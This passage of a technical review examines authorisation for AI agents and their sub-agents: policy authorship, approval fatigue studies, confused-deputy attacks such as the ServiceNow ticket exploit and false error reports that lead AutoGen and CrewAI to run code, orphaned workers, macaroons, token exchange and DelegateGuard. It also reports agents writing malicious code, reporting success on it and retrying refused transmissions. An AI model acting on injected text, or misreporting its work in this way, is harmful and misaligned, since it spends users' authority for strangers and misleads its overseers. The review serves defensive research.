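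All three depend on the agent having no other way to act. When Progent runs as a separate proxy, for example, it cannot check tools built into the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* compares six enforcement points and finds that checks closer to the model have more information about the task but are easier to bypass. The service that holds the data can run a check that is hard to bypass, but it often has only a valid credential to evaluate. The review therefore recommends checks in several places.

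### Who writes the policy

Mellafe Zuvic argues that the operator must write the policy and prevent the model from changing it. If the model could edit the list of verified accounts, the email that made it request the payout could also make it add the stranger's account to the list. A model also should not draft the list beforehand, fill it in at the start of a session or update it later.

Progent breaks this rule with some justification, because the model drafts the first policy from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything from a stranger. This protects users who type the whole request, but works less well when they paste in a customer's email or part of a web page, a risk that Zhu and colleagues include in their threat model. The model may also make the policy too broad by mistake.

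*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, which are easy to get wrong when written by hand. It also warns that hostile text in a tool's output could lead Progent to loosen the rules. The May 2026 version of Progent largely addresses this second objection with its solver, as long as someone reviews requests for wider permissions.

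An operator can reasonably write the limits that hold for every task and have a model draft narrower ones within them for each task. Progent supports this with fixed policies that override the task-specific ones. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes a similar design for coding agents, CapScope, which sets a ceiling on the agent's authority for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available.

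Whoever writes the policy also has to store it where neither the agent nor malware like SANDWORM_MODE can edit it.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

An agent may not know what access it needs until it has started a task, as with Alice's to-do list. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that useful agents need authority that can change during a task. But agents cannot simply choose their own permissions. The paper cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

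Hardy's struggle to write rules for opening files at Tymshare supports the objection. A business that writes rules for everything an agent might do will probably have the same trouble.

A policy doesn't need to foresee every action. A merchant has a few payout accounts and rarely changes them, so a strict list of allowed accounts causes little inconvenience. The agent can read public documentation without restriction. For actions in between, it can start with few permissions and request more, as in MiniScope and Progent. The operator can reserve strict rules for actions that move money, delete data or send it outside the company.

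Shell commands are much harder to control this way, because a command does not show what is in the program it runs. For example, a rule may allow an agent to run a project's setup script, whatever the script contains. A few specific commands would have been enough for Cline's triage agent. A general coding agent needs many more, so a sandbox and narrow credentials probably protect better than a list of allowed commands.

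### Asking a person

When no rule allows or forbids an action, the software can ask the user, but people get tired of these requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent had permission to proceed without asking. Some users had chosen this to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files.

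Some assistants offer to remember a user's answer to a permission request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since users may approve out of fatigue or pressure to deliver. Refusals can also leave users uncertain. When one interviewee refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

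Letting people write their own rules in advance worked poorly in an experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved each action, some relied on a model to review them, and some set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

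The participants who wrote rules did worst, blocking 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action and about 14 points less than the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in their group. They saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show exactly why the rules did worse. The experiment also involved no attacker; the agent overreached on its own.

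In simulations of tired users, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that showing fewer approval prompts helps only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter. It also warns against skipping a prompt because the agent attributes the request to the user, since a compromised agent could do that for any call.

The answer to approval fatigue is to ask users rarely and show them more each time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends showing the operation, its destination and values, the kind of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. The user should also be able to approve a narrower version of the operation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that already offer part of this. Some let the user edit the values, and others ask for approval of a whole plan.

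### Permitted calls that add up to harm

A prompt about the next action may leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. ScopeGate would allow the call if its policy listed the auditor's address, because the call doesn't show what the report contains.

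Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help. They recruited 80 volunteers, divided them among four versions of the prompt, and had each person judge six harmful and six legitimate requests. The harmful requests included this kind of case and simpler ones, such as requests with a forbidden recipient.

| What the person saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
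|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and exact values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The values, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People clearly made better decisions when they had more information. The evidence that the summary itself helped is weaker. Its estimated gain over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 19.7. The summary did not help with violations that depended on a link across several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests and took twice as long as with the short description.

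Software can do some of this work before a person sees the request. The monitor behind the summaries records which files the agent used to make each new file, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. When it also blocked calls, the rate of harmful effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. Besides clear violations, it blocked calls with incomplete records, which seems sensible when the alternative is sending out data of unknown origin.

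Another approach is to forbid certain combinations of permissions. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines such prohibitions with a ceiling for each role and a classifier that estimates what the task needs. For example, a company might bar an agent with access to payroll records from sending email outside the company. This is easy to enforce, but a similar rule for invoices would also stop the agent from sending the auditor the totals that the user wanted. To allow the totals and block the raw rows, the software has to track where the data came from.

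Payments can also add up, because ScopeGate's ceiling applies to each call and an agent could make a hundred separate refunds just below it. The idempotency key makes it harder to repeat the same refund but does not limit the number of different ones. A cap on the day's total would limit them without requiring any knowledge of the agent's reasons.

An agent can cause harm without making a suspicious transfer that a check could block. For example, an assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer a relationship that none of those sources reveals alone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* compares this to an old database problem, in which a person combines the answers to permitted queries to learn a protected fact. Database remedies such as adding noise to the answers do not work well for an agent that needs the exact time of a meeting.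 According to the review, limiting what an agent may learn by combining sources is one of the main unsolved problems in the field.

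## How authority passes from an agent to its sub-agents

An orchestrator can create a new sub-agent, which usually gets some of the orchestrator's authority and may get more than its task needs. The orchestrator can also call an existing sub-agent that already has tools and credentials, and this sub-agent may do things for the orchestrator that the orchestrator has no permission to do itself.

### What a new sub-agent inherits

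A new sub-agent may receive instructions, tools, credentials, and context such as the earlier conversation. How much it gets of each depends mostly on the software around the model, and some of that software passes on a great deal by default.

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examines OpenClaw, the agent that the altered Cline release installed. When OpenClaw starts a long-lived sub-agent, it passes on its standing instruction files, its tool settings and, in practice, the whole conversation so far. It also adds its own login profiles as a fallback. By default, the sub-agent can use every tool except those for managing other agents' sessions.

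In one test, the researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever it saw the word "popcorn", then had it create a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. When they sent the sub-agent a message containing "popcorn", it also read out the file, although nobody had given it that rule. A hostile instruction in the main agent's conversation could spread in the same way.

In another test, a sub-agent ran a disguised program and set it to start at every login. OpenClaw didn't block any step or ask for approval. The test shows how much authority the sub-agent had, but not how easily a stranger could take control of it, because the researchers gave the orders themselves. They had also turned on command-line access. They repeated the attacks with five models from other companies and report that all five were vulnerable, but give no success rates.

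Cai and colleagues compared OpenClaw with two other open-source agents, Agent Zero and Hermes. Agent Zero and Hermes create each sub-agent for a single job and start it from a prompt written for its role, so hostile text reaches a sub-agent only if the parent includes it. Neither strictly limits a sub-agent's tools to those its role requires. The researchers think both are safer than OpenClaw mainly because they have fewer features.

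Even when software assigns tools by role, the role's name can be misleading. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, describes a sub-agent that one of them, OpenCode, creates for exploring a project. By default, this sub-agent has a shell but no file-writing tools. A shell can usually write files too, so the role isn't read-only unless something else restricts the commands.

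An agent's credentials may depend on where it runs rather than on its role. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a system in which an agent's access to files, the network and credentials follows the permissions of its environment. This is ambient authority, much as in Unix. A sub-agent that needs one login can therefore use any other login available in the same environment.

*Parallax* (2026) proposes a much stricter design. Each sub-agent runs in its own sandbox and receives only a description of its task. It cannot see the orchestrator's conversation, load extra tools or create more sub-agents. Hostile text in the conversation therefore cannot reach it unless the orchestrator copies that text into the task description. But the conversation also contains the user's restrictions, and the sub-agent won't see any that the orchestrator leaves out of the description.

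### Why "only for this task" gets lost

Users often don't state the restriction in the first place. Someone who asks for a summary of invoices assumes the agent won't pay them. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out, such a request expresses a goal, and the model has to infer which operations it permits.

The orchestrator rewrites the request for the sub-agent, usually in a shorter form. It may drop a restriction that seems irrelevant to the smaller task, or one that it only inferred. A message asking a finance agent to handle an invoice can look complete even if it omits that the user wanted only a summary.

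The credential normally doesn't contain the restriction either. An OAuth scope can permit its holder to read files, but it can't specify which task the files are for, who may receive the results, or that the permission ends when the task does. The credential may also identify only the software running the sub-agent, not the user. The review uses the term "authority drift" for the combined effect, in which the permission that reaches a tool is broader, harder to trace or longer-lasting than the one the user gave.

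*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points out that a parent agent may decide a sub-agent's task while the parent is running, which makes it hard for administrators to set fixed permissions for each kind of sub-agent in advance. The paper proposes that the orchestrator check each requested permission against the task and that separate software enforce the result. This is sound only if the check doesn't depend on a model that has just read a stranger's message.

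A standard handover format with a field for permitted operations would make an agent less likely to omit the restriction when it delegates a task. The sub-agent's model could still attempt other operations, so an enforcement point also has to check each operation against that field.

### The invoice example, hop by hop

The hypothetical invoice example in the first section, from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, shows how a restriction can disappear without any single check failing. The user wanted only a summary, but the orchestrator sent an email's payment request to a finance sub-agent without passing on that restriction.

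The review describes only the last check, on the credential. The other checks in this table are ones that a typical system would make.

| Hop | Who supplied the authority? | Who chose the action? | What did the system check? | What could the check not detect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user gives the orchestrator the task | The user, who gave it access to the inbox | The user | Whether the user could open the inbox | That the user wanted a summary and nothing else |
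| The orchestrator reads the message | The user, through the same access | The user, who asked for a summary of the inbox | Whether the orchestrator could read the inbox | That the message contained a stranger's instruction |
| The orchestrator calls the finance sub-agent | The operator, who connected the two agents | The author of the message | Whether the orchestrator could call this sub-agent | That the original task was read-only |
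| The sub-agent calls the payment tool | Whoever gave the sub-agent its credential | The author of the message | Whether the sub-agent had this tool | That the orchestrator had taken the request from an email |
| The payment service pays | The owner of the account, who let this credential make payments | The author of the message | Whether the credential was valid | Everything that happened before the call |

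The orchestrator may have had no permission to make payments. A company that gave one agent access to the inbox and another the payment credential would have followed the usual advice on least privilege for each agent. But because the first could call the second, a message in the inbox could still lead to a payment.

Checking the user's own permissions would stop the payment only if the user could not approve payments and the sub-agent passed on the user's identity.

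The attack may be easier to stop at the third hop. If the software records the task as read-only before the orchestrator opens any messages, an enforcement point can block the orchestrator from connecting to an agent that makes payments. It wouldn't need to detect the hostile message or interpret invoices.

### Agents that call on stronger agents

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats this kind of handover as the main form of the confused deputy problem among agents. An agent that lacks a permission asks another agent that has it, and the other accepts the request as legitimate. In a variant, the first agent configures and launches a new agent that has the missing permission. To prevent the variant, Cai and colleagues propose that a parent agent should not be able to grant any permission it does not hold. This rule would not have stopped the invoice payment, because somebody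 else had already given the finance sub-agent its credential.

Aaron Costello, then at the security company AppOmni, demonstrated the problem in ServiceNow's Now Assist, a commercial product that companies use for jobs such as sorting support tickets:

1. A user with few privileges created a ticket with instructions in its description.
2. An administrator asked an agent to process the ticket.
3. This agent could not carry out the instructions alone, so the platform found another agent that could read and change records.
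4. The other agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read them.

The agents ran with the privileges of the administrator who had started the task, so the access checks passed. In other tests, Costello got the agents to give a user the administrator role and to email records to an outsider. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. AppOmni gives no success rates, so the work shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

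Three defaults made this easier. The available models supported searching for other agents, the platform grouped agents from the same chat channel into one team, and it let them find each other. Many administrators probably did not know they had connected a ticket reader to an agent that could edit records.

Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". ServiceNow also considered the behaviour intended, and AppOmni reports only one change, which is clearer documentation. Customers can protect themselves by requiring approval for tools that edit records or send email, and by putting agents with different jobs in separate teams. AppOmni (2025) had a commercial reason to publicise the risk, because it launched a product to monitor these agents in the same month, but the settings it recommends are part of ServiceNow's platform.

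### Agents that trust each other's messages

A sub-agent may carry out a request from another agent that it would refuse from another source. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model in its tests ran a malicious command when another agent asked for it. The attack needed no hidden instructions. Cai and colleagues, summarising the same work, note that some of these models had resisted the same request when it came through direct prompt injection.

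Orchestrators can trust their sub-agents just as readily. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes attacks on the open-source systems AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. The attacks exploit the status reports an orchestrator uses to determine whether a step worked and what to try next. A user asks the system to open a web page that contains a false error report. The sub-agent that reads the page passes the report to the orchestrator, which treats the error as real, and another sub-agent runs the attacker's program to try to fix it.

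Whoever wrote the page chose the code that would run with the user's authority. Triedman and colleagues distinguish this attack from ordinary prompt injection because it targets the coordination between agents. The broader definition of prompt injection still covers it, since a stranger's text directs a model.

The paper reports average success rates of 45% to 64% for the web attack, depending on the system and its orchestrator. Its figures for individual models imply a higher range of about 49% to 77%. The paper seems to have swapped AutoGen's web-page average with its local-file average. With one AutoGen orchestrator and GPT-4o mini, the attack succeeded every time.

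Systems using GPT-4o never ran this kind of malicious program when the researchers asked them to directly, and they refused outright in 72% of trials. In the web attack, they ran it in 58% to 90% of trials. Older prompt injection texts almost never worked. A company that tested only whether each model refuses harmful requests would have badly underestimated the risk.

Sometimes one agent's refusal did not stop the others. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write a malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote one, with a comment warning people not to run it, and a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent noted in its code that the program was malicious but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to go ahead.

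These tests used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now old. Current models would probably resist more often, as some did in the *GitInject* tests, but it is unclear by how much.

### Workers that outlive their task

When somebody stops an orchestrator, its sub-agents may keep running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats these orphaned sub-agents as an authorisation failure, because they go on using permissions after the task that justified those permissions has ended.

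Useful features can let agents work after a user disconnects or a task is cancelled. *Prime Agent* keeps an agent's session running when the user's program disconnects, so that a long job can continue. Many frameworks also queue work, and *DelegateGuard* warns that a worker may start a queued job after somebody has cancelled the orchestrator's task.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a task can continue after the operator cancels it. The operator revokes the token that started the task and sees the local program exit. By then, a queue has accepted a message and an outside provider has made a reservation, so a remote worker can still read the message and complete the transaction.

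Stopping that worker may also be a mistake, because it may be working on somebody else's task as well, and that person would lose legitimate work. But if the operator leaves it running, the worker may keep the cancelled task's authority. This is close to Hardy's problem with the compiler, since one program has authority from two sources and has to keep them separate.

Corrections can also fail to reach a running sub-agent. An OpenClaw sub-agent starts with a copy of its parent's context, and later changes to the parent's context do not update that copy. If the user withdraws an instruction, or somebody removes hostile text from the parent's conversation, the sub-agent can keep using the old version.

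Cai and colleagues ran a slightly different test for this problem. The main agent read a shared file marked safe, a sub-agent changed the file, and the main agent then recorded it as verified. This is an old type of software fault, in which something changes between the check and the use. The result supports the point that the agents did not tell each other about changes, but nobody in the test withdrew an instruction.

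Stopping another agent also requires authority. In a further test, the researchers told one sub-agent, which reported the price of Bitcoin, to terminate another, which was tracking the price. The first sub-agent did so, although it was not the second's parent. An attacker could use the same weakness to stop an agent that monitors the others. The first sub-agent must have used some tool, because a model cannot end another process by reasoning alone, although the paper attributes the termination to the agent's reasoning rather than to a separate tool call. An enforcement point that covered every tool could have blocked the termination.

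*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that an orchestrator pass a shutdown signal to all its sub-agents, and that operators set time limits and cap the number of agents. Time limits are a good backup because they stop sub-agents that miss the signal. But they are a poor measure of whether a task is over, since a token can remain valid after the work is done or expire halfway through a legitimate job. It is safer to check before each important action that the original task is still active.

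### What common frameworks provide

Developers can add such checks themselves, but they get little help from the frameworks. In *Delegation Without Trust*, published in August 2026, Panduranga Sai Varma Dantuluri and Jyotirmoy Sundi compared three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, with the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol. They assumed that an attacker fully controls what the model writes, and asked whether the agent could then exceed the authority somebody had given it. They considered four threats:

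- **Confused deputy:** a stranger's text makes an agent use its legitimate authority for the stranger's goal.
- **Token theft:** an attacker copies a credential and uses it from somewhere else.
- **Privilege escalation:** a stranger's text makes an agent obtain or use permissions that its task does not require.
- **Compromised sub-agent:** an attacker controls a sub-agent whose authority is broader than its task.

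These overlap. The invoice payment is a confused deputy attack, and it is also privilege escalation, since a summary requires no permission to pay.

From the threats, Dantuluri and Sundi derived eight requirements. By their assessment, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen meet none of them by default, while MCP meets some:

| Requirement | Does MCP meet it by default? |
|---|---|
| 1. Every agent's authority is traceable to a person's grant | Partly |
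| 2. A handover can narrow authority but never widen it | No |
| 3. A credential works only for the agent that received it | Partly |
| 4. Credentials expire quickly | Yes |
| 5. Keys and secrets change automatically | Partly |
| 6. Revoking a permission takes effect promptly at every enforcement point | Partly |
| 7. A tamper-evident log links each action to the chain of delegation behind it | No |
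| 8. Software outside the model decides what to allow | Partly |

None of the three frameworks prevents any of the four threats by default, though MCP partly prevents token theft because each token names the server it is for and other servers should reject it. MCP has no rule to narrow authority when one agent passes work to another, which the invoice example needed.

The evidence behind these ratings varies. The researchers ran only LangGraph, with a scripted stand-in for the model. This is a reasonable way to test whether the framework would block a bad call, but it cannot show how often a real model would make one. They rated CrewAI and AutoGen by reading the relevant code, and MCP by reading its specification. The paper is also inconsistent about MCP. MCP gets partial credit for requirements 5 and 6 in the first table, but a second table, on what each standard could provide, lists both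 as outside MCP's scope.

The researchers had a reason to find a gap, since they work for VotalAI, which sells a product in this area called LLM Shield, and their paper presents an authorisation broker meant to fill it. But Mellafe Zuvic reached the same conclusion about LangGraph in a separate audit, and the finding is not very controversial, because none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system.

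Seventeen months after Triedman and colleagues published their attack, AutoGen and CrewAI still had no built-in check that would refuse an out-of-scope call from a hijacked agent. Any improvement in resisting such attacks since the paper would have to come from better models or from checks that developers add.

MCP's rules help only where people apply them. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey in which Zhou and colleagues found that more than 40% of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet offered their tools without any authentication. Zhou's team also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

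## Delegated permissions that can only be narrowed

An orchestrator that is only allowed to read an inbox should not be able to give a sub-agent permission to pay invoices. Attenuation prevents this by requiring that a delegated grant never be wider than the grant it came from, though it may be narrower. A grant is a record of what its holder may do, with which data, to which destinations and for how long. LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and MCP do not apply this rule by default, although designers of distributed systems have had ways to enforce it for decades.

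### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a bearer token whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. The name plays on "cookie", the token a browser stores to keep somebody logged in.

A macaroon consists of a random identifier, a list of restrictions and a code. The service computes the code with HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Nobody can recover the key from the string, or compute the string for a new message without the key.

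Each code also serves as the key for the next one. Let K be a secret that only the service knows, n the identifier, and c₁, c₂ and so on the restrictions. Then

σ₀ = HMAC(K, n),

σᵢ = HMAC(σᵢ₋₁, cᵢ).

The macaroon contains n, all the restrictions and only the last code. The table adapts an example from the paper, in which a storage service keeps data in numbered blocks. The service gives the user a macaroon for all the blocks, and the user passes a narrower one to an orchestrator, which passes a still narrower one to a sub-agent.

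| Holder | Restrictions | Code in the macaroon |
|---|---|---|
| The user | None | σ₀ = HMAC(K, n) |
| The orchestrator | Blocks 100 to 500 | σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, "blocks 100 to 500") |
| The sub-agent | Blocks 100 to 500, reading only | σ₂ = HMAC(σ₁, "reading only") |

When the sub-agent makes a request, the service recomputes the codes, starting from K. If the result matches σ₂, nobody has changed the list, and the service then checks that the request satisfies every restriction in the list.

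Suppose the sub-agent deletes "reading only" so that it can write to block 200. The service now expects σ₁, which the orchestrator kept, and the sub-agent cannot work back from σ₂ to σ₁. Changing "reading only" to "writing only" would also require σ₁. The sub-agent can add a restriction, because it can compute σ₃ from σ₂, but this only narrows the macaroon's permissions.

In *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (2013), López-Alt turned this argument into a formal definition and proof. Under the definition, an attacker may collect any number of genuine macaroons and wins by producing a valid one that is neither in the collection nor an extension of a macaroon in it. Removing a restriction therefore counts as forgery. López-Alt proved that the attacker's chance of winning is negligible if the underlying cryptographic functions are sound.

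The proof does not cover whether anybody adds the right restrictions. An orchestrator can pass on its own macaroon unchanged, and might well do so if a stranger is influencing it. The service must also be able to check each restriction. A mail service can check that a request only reads messages, but not that the requester wants them for a summary.

In Birgisson and colleagues' design, a holder can add a restriction that requires fresh proof from a named third party, for example that the user is still logged in. The proof may be valid for only a few seconds. A company could use the same method to require an approval service to confirm each payment.

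Only the issuing service can check an ordinary macaroon, because the check requires K and anyone with K can create new macaroons. This is inconvenient when services at several companies need to verify the same delegation. Biscuit, a later design, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures, so anyone with the issuer's public key can check a token but not create one. Signatures are slower. In the 2014 measurements, an RSA signature took 458 microseconds and an HMAC took 2.8, but both times are small compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

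### Narrowing by the holder or by an issuer

In OAuth token exchange, the issuer does the narrowing. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the procedure:

1. A program sends the authorisation server the token it holds. It can name the service it wants to call and the scopes it needs, and can add a second token that identifies whoever will act.
2. The server checks the tokens and applies its own policy.
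3. The server returns a new token, which may have fewer scopes and a short life. The standard's first example lasts one minute.

The standard allows the new token to be narrower but does not require it, so attenuation depends on the server's policy.

A token can also record who is acting for whom. If an orchestrator passes a task to a sub-agent, the new token can name the user, the sub-agent as the current actor and the orchestrator as an earlier one. But the service that receives the token must ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. In the invoice example, the token could show that the request had come through an agent that reads email, but under the standard the payment service could not refuse it for that reason. Only the authorisation server could take this into account, when it issued the token.

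Issuer-side narrowing gives the operator one place to apply policy and log handovers. But every handover needs a round trip to the server, and delegation stops if the server is down.

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a token format for agents in which the holder again does the narrowing. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit as a proposal for a standard. Each token lists the tools an agent may call and the argument values it may use, and the agent signs a narrower token for the next agent. A service with the original issuer's public key can check the whole chain without contacting the issuer. If a token restricts any of a tool's arguments, the service rejects every argument the token does not mention.

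Every token also contains a hash of its parent. Suppose an agent holds tokens for two tasks, A and B, with similar permissions, and derives a third token from A's. Without the hash, somebody could present the third token as part of task B, and every other check might pass.

Asor (2026), in *Agent Delegation Chain*, objects to macaroons because every verifier must hold the secret key, and to Biscuit because it has its own data format and an embedded logic engine. Asor's draft instead builds on existing OAuth formats and is intended to converge with Niyikiza's.

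A service that checks tokens without contacting the issuer may not learn that a token has been revoked. Niyikiza leaves revocation of individual tokens out of the draft and recommends short token lifetimes. The September 2026 version of *Agent Delegation Chain* reuses an existing format for publishing the status of tokens, and services would have to check that published status.

For agents inside one company, narrowing by an issuer is probably better, because the orchestrator is the component most exposed to hostile text and the company has a server that can apply current policy and cancel permissions. Narrowing by the holder makes more sense when agents belong to different organisations or have poor network connections.

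### Tying a token to one program

Attenuation limits what a thief can do with a stolen bearer token, but the thief can still use it. Only the program that received a sender-constrained token can use it.

To bind a token to a program, the issuer puts the program's public key, or a hash of it, in the token. The program keeps the matching private key and proves possession of it when opening a connection or by signing each request. Someone who copies the token from a log or a message cannot provide this proof. *Delegation Without Trust* lists two OAuth standards for this, mutual TLS and DPoP. It also describes SPIFFE, a system that gives each running program a cryptographic identity and renews its keys automatically.

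In Niyikiza's draft, the signature covers the name of the tool and the exact values in the call. An attacker who intercepts a signed request cannot change the amount or the recipient, but could send the same request again within about a minute. For payments and other irreversible actions, the service must therefore track which signatures it has already accepted.

If Cline's npm token had been bound to a private key in this way, the intruder could not have used it from another machine on 17 February without that key. Binding would not have helped with the triage agent, though, because a hijacked agent makes its requests from the right program and signs them with the right key.

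### DelegateGuard's grants

DelegateGuard, published in October 2026 by researchers at Ho Chi Minh City University of Technology, keeps the grants in a table at an enforcement point. Agents receive only identifiers for its entries. The enforcement point checks every tool call, message between agents, write to shared memory and handover.

A grant in *DelegateGuard* has seven fields:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩.

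The last column of the table shows a plausible first grant for the user who wants a summary of the invoices in an inbox.

| Field | What it records | For the invoice summary |
|---|---|---|
| h, holder | The agent that may use the grant | The orchestrator |
| p, purpose | The task | Summarising invoices |
| L, labels | The kinds of data the agent may handle | Invoice emails |
| O, operations | What the agent may do | Read, summarise, send, delegate |
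| S, sinks | Where the agent may send data | The reply to the user, messages to other agents |
| d, depth | How many more handovers may follow | 1 |
| r, revoked | Whether somebody has cancelled the grant | No |

The first grant comes from a "trusted adapter", ordinary software that matches the user's task to a template. The connector for each data source attaches the labels, so a model does not have to determine whether an email is confidential.

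Suppose an agent hₐ proposes to use operation oₐ for purpose pₐ, moving data with labels Lₐ to sink sₐ. The enforcement point allows this only if

hₐ = h, pₐ ≼ p, oₐ ∈ O, Lₐ ⊆ L, sₐ ∈ S,

and nobody has revoked this grant or any grant above it. The symbol ≼ means that one purpose is the same as another or falls within it, as "summarising invoices / formatting" falls within "summarising invoices". The check refuses an action that fails any one of these conditions, and it records the reason.

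An agent that delegates work asks for a child grant. The enforcement point creates it only if the parent grant is still active and

p′ ≼ p, L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S, d′ < d,

where the marked letters belong to the child. Since the depth falls at every handover, the chain must end. An agent with depth 0 cannot delegate at all.

Revoking a grant also revokes every grant below it in the chain. If a worker starts a queued job after somebody has cancelled the task, the enforcement point finds a revoked grant in the chain and refuses the worker's request. The prototype has no expiry times, but a deployment could add them and let a child grant expire earlier than its parent, never later.

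This form of revocation also helps when one worker serves two tasks, because the operator can cancel one task's grant and leave the worker running for the other. Revocation can't undo an action that an outside provider has already completed.

### Where DelegateGuard would refuse the invoice payment

The adapter creates the first grant before the orchestrator opens any email. The orchestrator then reads the stranger's message and turns to the finance sub-agent for the payment. DelegateGuard can refuse at two points:

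1. **At the handover.** If the orchestrator requests a child grant that includes paying, the enforcement point refuses, because the first grant contains neither that operation nor the payment service as a sink.
2. **At the payment.** The orchestrator might request an acceptable child grant, for example to format the summary, and ask for the payment in the text of its message. The sub-agent may be fooled, but its call to the payment tool then fails on the operation, the sink and the purpose.

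It does not matter that the orchestrator left out the read-only restriction when it rewrote the task, because the restriction is in the grant.

However, this works only if the finance sub-agent has no other way to pay. In the original example it had its own payment credential, which the operator would have to move behind the enforcement point. Niyikiza likewise argues, about confused deputies in general, that an agent should act under the permission it received for the current task, not under standing authority of its own.

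A sub-agent shared between tasks can still misuse its authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that delegation can branch and merge, so one agent may receive authority from several sources. Suppose the finance sub-agent also has a live grant from a colleague to pay some invoices. A request from the stranger's email could lead it to use that grant, and the payment would be allowed if it was within the colleague's limits. The sub-agent would then be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Using a separate sub-agent for each task avoids this.

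### How DelegateGuard performed

The researchers built 45 attacks by combining five office workflows, three places to hide the hostile text and three kinds of violation. The violations were sending data to an outsider, creating a child grant that was too broad, and acting after revocation. Each attack had a legitimate counterpart, so a system that blocked everything would have failed.

With scripted requests, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. *DelegateGuard* acknowledges that any program that applied the rules correctly would get this result. The same is true of a run over 517,401 emails from the energy company Enron, which mainly shows that the software can handle that many, since it doesn't process the emails' contents.

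The tests with language models are better evidence of the danger. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked it every time. Both models are small and date from 2024, and a current flagship model would probably propose the attacker's action far less often. But the enforcement point applies the same rules whichever model makes the request.

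In a longer test, agents using Qwen2.5-7B exchanged messages, received the reason for each refusal and could revise their plan once. Half of the 90 runs were attacks. The agents proposed 102 unsafe actions, and in one run the model retried a forbidden transmission after it was refused. Without protection, data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs (84%). With DelegateGuard, it leaked in 9 (20%), and the agents completed all 45 legitimate tasks.

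All nine leaks were in the same workflow, in which an agent reviews code that contains an undisclosed security flaw and posts a comment. The comment is a permitted sink, but outsiders can read it. DelegateGuard allows the comment without reading it, so a hijacked agent can include details of the flaw. DelegateGuard stopped none of the nine attacks on this workflow and all 36 attacks on the others. Larger models did not solve the problem. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-72B also leaked at a rate of 0.20, again only through review comments. The researchers prove that no check that ignores the content and amount of data can close this gap.

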